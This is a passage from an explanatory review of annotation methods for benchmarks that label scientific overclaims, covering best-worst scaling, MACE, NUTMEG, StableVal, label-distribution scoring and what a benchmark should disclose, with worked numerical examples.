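Researchers can also ask annotators narrower questions instead of asking whether a claim overclaims, as Koroleva and Paroubek planned to do for spin. In the next stage of the MISSCI project, annotators worked out how each false claim departed from its source. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it had found that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection, but only in cell cultures and with a different coronavirus. Annotators recorded each gap, the false assumption needed to bridge it and the type of fallacy involved.

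On average, an annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version. When at least two annotators had found the same gap, their agreement on the type of fallacy was 0.52 (alpha). Some fallacies overlap so much that Glockner and colleagues accepted more than one answer. For example, someone who applies a finding about the virus's spike protein to the vaccine's spike protein may be treating two different things as equivalent or using an ambiguous term.

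Narrower questions therefore do not guarantee agreement, and Wührl and colleagues also got kappas of about 0.2 with them. They are more useful for finding out whether annotators read a claim differently or have different thresholds for calling it an overclaim. The extra questions take longer to answer, and someone still has to combine the answers into a verdict.

### Comparing items

Annotators with different thresholds may still rank claims in the same order, and best-worst scaling makes use of this. Annotators see several items, usually four, and pick the most and least extreme, as Wührl and colleagues' annotators did for sensationalism. Suppose an annotator sees the three original nap headlines and a fourth, "Napping cures forgetfulness". They pick the fourth as the biggest overclaim and "Afternoon naps linked to better memory" as the smallest. These two answers settle five of the six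 pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Each item appears in several sets. Its score is the fraction of its appearances in which people chose it as the most extreme, minus the fraction in which they chose it as the least extreme. Scores range from −1 to 1. A headline chosen as the biggest overclaim in 25% of its appearances and the smallest in 15% would score 0.10.

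Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using either best-worst scaling or a nine-point scale. Workers who rated the same term twice on the nine-point scale gave a different answer 37% of the time.

Rankings from two halves of the annotations had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For phrases with words such as "might" and "should", the correlations were 0.96 and 0.80. Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations as the rating scale to reach 0.95.

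*Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that ordinary agreement measures do not suit best-worst scaling, because disagreement about two similar items helps give them the similar scores they should have.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage when people compared two chatbot answers. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate ratings. Their study used pairs instead of sets of four, so it does not directly contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that comparing is not always easier than rating. Judging overclaims is also harder than judging whether a word is positive, because an annotator may have to read four studies to compare four headlines.

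A ranking also doesn't show how many headlines in a set are overclaims. All four could be, or none, so researchers who need yes-or-no labels still have to choose a cut-off.

### Weighting annotators by competence

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), a statistical method from 2013, gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. It assumes that every item has one true label, and that an annotator either gives that label or "spams", meaning they answer without regard to it. MACE uses the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate how often each one spams, so it needs no answer key. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) points out that MACE does not discard anyone's labels.

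Suppose MACE estimates that Ana answers properly 90% of the time, while Ben and Carl do so only 20% of the time. If they choose at random between two labels when they spam, Ana is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%. Ana marks a headline as an overclaim, but Ben and Carl pass it. If overclaims and sound headlines are equally common, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- If the headline is an overclaim, the probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152.
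- If it is not, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

The probability that it is an overclaim is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, although the majority passed it.

This works well if Ben and Carl are careless. But if most annotators are lenient and Ana is strict, MACE may treat her consistent judgments as spam. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of whom held a minority view on some items. As the share of those items grew, MACE still recovered the majority's view accurately but became worse at recovering the minority's.

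Their alternative, NUTMEG, infers a separate label for each group of annotators. In a simulation, its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, but the simulated annotators followed NUTMEG's assumptions, which favours it. NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as input. Grouping by age or profession may not separate strict annotators from lenient ones, although Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could group people by how they label.

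### StableVal

StableVal, which Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, introduced, uses estimates of annotators' reliability to rank AI models. Its aim is a ranking that changes little when the annotators change. It works in six steps:

1. People label each model's responses, for example as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The program takes the majority label as its first guess at the truth.
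2. For each annotator, it estimates how often they give each label to responses of each true quality. This table can reveal that someone is strict or lenient as well as careless.
3. It uses the tables, and how common each quality level is, to calculate the probability that each response is incorrect, partly correct or correct.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.
5. It gives each response partial credit based on these probabilities. If "partly correct" is worth 0.5 and "correct" is worth 1, a response with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.
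6. It averages each model's credits, then repeatedly resamples the responses to calculate a confidence interval.

The first four steps resemble Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. The version in the comparison then chose the most probable label, which would give this response full credit. StableVal keeps the uncertainty, so a small change in the probabilities cannot turn a 0 into a 1.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets by repeatedly leaving out some annotators. The table shows how much a system's rank typically varied. Lower figures mean more stable rankings.

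| Dataset | Systems ranked | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | StableVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abusive conversations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

StableVal did best on MT-Bench, where all annotators agreed on only 16.6% of responses. But with the full set of annotators, it ranked the six models in the same order as a majority vote. ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak tests because each has only two systems, whose scores clearly differ. StableVal did slightly worse on MSLR, which has only 39 responses and two annotators.

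Simulations gave mixed results too. With three labels per response, a common number in practice, StableVal's rankings were slightly more stable than a majority vote's, but its scores were less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0057 compared with 0.0048. With five or more labels, StableVal was more accurate than the majority vote. Dawid–Skene had the smallest error in every simulation.

StableVal assumes that each response has one true quality level and that annotators make mistakes independently once that level is fixed. It also needs enough labels from each person to estimate how they tend to label. Bonagiri and colleagues argue mathematically that its rankings become stable as the number of responses grows, if these assumptions hold. If most annotators trust confident prose, their mistakes are not independent, and StableVal may treat the few who disagree as unreliable.

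A stable ranking can also be wrong. For example, ranking models alphabetically would be perfectly stable but would not measure overclaiming. If strict annotators prefer one model and lenient annotators prefer another, no calculation can show which threshold for overclaiming a user should want.

### Keeping the label distribution

Instead of choosing a single label, researchers can keep every answer and score models against the share of annotators who chose each label. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes what a single label hides, including the minority's answers, the size of the majority and any ties. If 60% of annotators call a headline an overclaim, it gets the same majority label as a headline that everyone calls an overclaim.

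Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, uses a squared-error score, also called a Brier score:

score = sum over labels of (model's probability − share of annotators)²

Lower scores are better. For the headline that 60% of annotators call an overclaim, the score works out as follows:

| Model's probability of "overclaim" | Calculation | Score | Against the majority label |
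|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0² + 0² | 0 | Right |
| 45% | 0.15² + 0.15² | 0.045 | Wrong |
| 100% | 0.4² + 0.4² | 0.32 | Right |
| 0% | 0.6² + 0.6² | 0.72 | Wrong |

The model that answers 45% is much closer to the annotators than the one that answers 100%, but only the second matches the majority label. Other formulas penalize errors differently. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that stopped using cross-entropy, a common measure, because it could behave counterintuitively. For ordered scales, the competition used a distance that penalizes a model more for being several steps off than for one. It also had systems predict each annotator's own labels, which tests whether a system can recognize a consistently strict annotator.

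The labels used for scoring can change which model appears better calibrated. Scoring against majority labels penalizes a model for being 60% confident when 60% of people agree. Kohli trained language models on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, using either the majority labels or the full distributions. The models trained on majority labels had lower calibration error than the others when scored against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but higher error when scored against the distributions (0.090 versus 0.031).

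Estimating a distribution takes many annotators per item because a small panel gives a poor estimate. If 60% of all potential annotators would mark a headline, most members of a random panel of five will not mark it about 32% of the time. The standard error of the panel's percentage is 22 points with five people and 7 points with fifty. In Kohli's experiments, about ten annotators per item were enough to train a model to match the distributions fairly well, but training it to identify which items divide people took 20 to 50.

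Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that comparisons between models can be more repeatable with fewer items and as many as 100 labels for each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that one rating per document gives more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents, but it did not test large panels. One rating per item may suit developers who only want to rank models, but it cannot show whether people disagree about an item.

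*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that matching the annotators' distribution is not the same as making good decisions. It instead uses disagreement to set the penalty for a mistake, so a model loses more for misjudging a headline that nearly everyone calls an overclaim than for misjudging one that divides people. Matching the distribution also reproduces annotators' errors. If 60% of annotators marked a headline as an overclaim but a third of them had misread it, a model that predicted 60% would repeat their mistake.

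### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if other annotators would reproduce them, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to. Researchers can raise agreement by asking annotators about surface wording, as Peters and Chin-Yee did with tense, but the labels may then measure something other than overclaiming. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can stop annotators from using what they know about the world.

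Suppose a project labels a headline an overclaim if and only if it contains a causal verb. Everyone applies the rule perfectly, but it mislabels 24 of 100 headlines, because some causal verbs report randomized trials and some overclaims contain no causal verb. In another project, annotators use their own judgment. Each is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, so two of them agree on only 68% of headlines.

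| Labels from | Correct |
|---|---|
| The rule, with any number of annotators | 76% |
| One annotator's judgment | 80% |
| A majority of three annotators | 90% |
| A majority of five annotators | 94% |

The project with much lower agreement has better labels, and adding annotators improves them further. Real annotators share some of their mistakes, so voting would help less in practice. A rule can still be better for counting wording changes over several years, or if it rarely differs from careful judgment. To check how often it differs, people who have read the studies should judge a random sample of headlines, including some that the rule passed.

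### One label or many

Some researchers think benchmarks should publish the distribution of annotators' labels because often no single label is correct. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the data are truly uncertain, the distribution is the correct answer rather than a rough estimate of one true label. If 40% of readers think "linked to" implies a cause, a writer or an AI developer has good reason to want to know that.

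The case for a single label is that people often have to make a decision. An editor either changes a headline or leaves it alone, and a developer needs to know which answers to correct. This case is strongest when a stated policy fixes the yardstick and threshold in advance. Under one policy, annotators could treat "Nurses who nap have better memories" as a claim about all nurses and mark it as an overclaim because the study covered one city. Another policy could allow findings to extend to other members of the same profession. Either policy gives the headline one correct label, so an adjudicator can correct annotators' mistakes.

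A policy can also make a contested choice look settled, so it matters who sets the policy. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters for a company's question-answering tool, one much stricter than the other. They asked 80 people who resembled the tool's users about a set of 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), but the answers leaned towards flagging, so they chose the stricter filter. People can disagree about individual items and still provide evidence about where to set a threshold.

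The choice between publishing a distribution of labels and applying a policy depends on why the annotators disagreed. If a 60/40 split arises because readers understand a headline in two ways, it reflects an ambiguity in the headline and is worth publishing. If it arises because the project hired six strict annotators and four lenient ones, it mostly reflects who was hired. When annotators differ in how strict they are, a policy is more informative than a distribution, provided that users can see the policy and reject it.

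Benchmarks can also publish both majority labels and distributions. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses majority labels to score the part of a benchmark where people largely agree, and distributions to score the rest. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) provides the raw ratings, the distributions, MACE's labels and a majority label that requires 70% agreement. It labels items below 70% as disagreements, which would include the headline with a 60/40 split.

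### What a benchmark should disclose

Kraus and Kroll report that published studies of language technology rarely describe their labelling tasks and analyses adequately. To judge the labels in an overclaim benchmark, a reader would need to know:

- what annotators compared each claim with, and whether they saw a quote, an abstract or the whole study
- the full guidelines, including the threshold, borderline examples and any changes after the pilot
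- how many people labelled each item, who they were, how they were trained and whether they helped design the project
- how well they agreed before any discussion, for each kind of overclaim and each label, and how common each label was
- how many disagreements there were, who settled them and whether that person had seen earlier answers or a model's verdict
- whether anyone checked that the labels measure overclaiming and not just a feature of the wording
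- how the models' scores and rankings change under a stricter and a more lenient threshold.

The benchmark should also include each annotator's label for every item, with an anonymous code that stays the same across items. Leonardelli and colleagues released their datasets in this form, alongside the combined labels. The codes help readers spot strict annotators and avoid mistaking the habits of a few annotators for a real difference between two models. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a model and a deliberately worsened copy, using a dataset in which the same people had labelled whole batches of comments. When they accounted for these repeat annotators, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.
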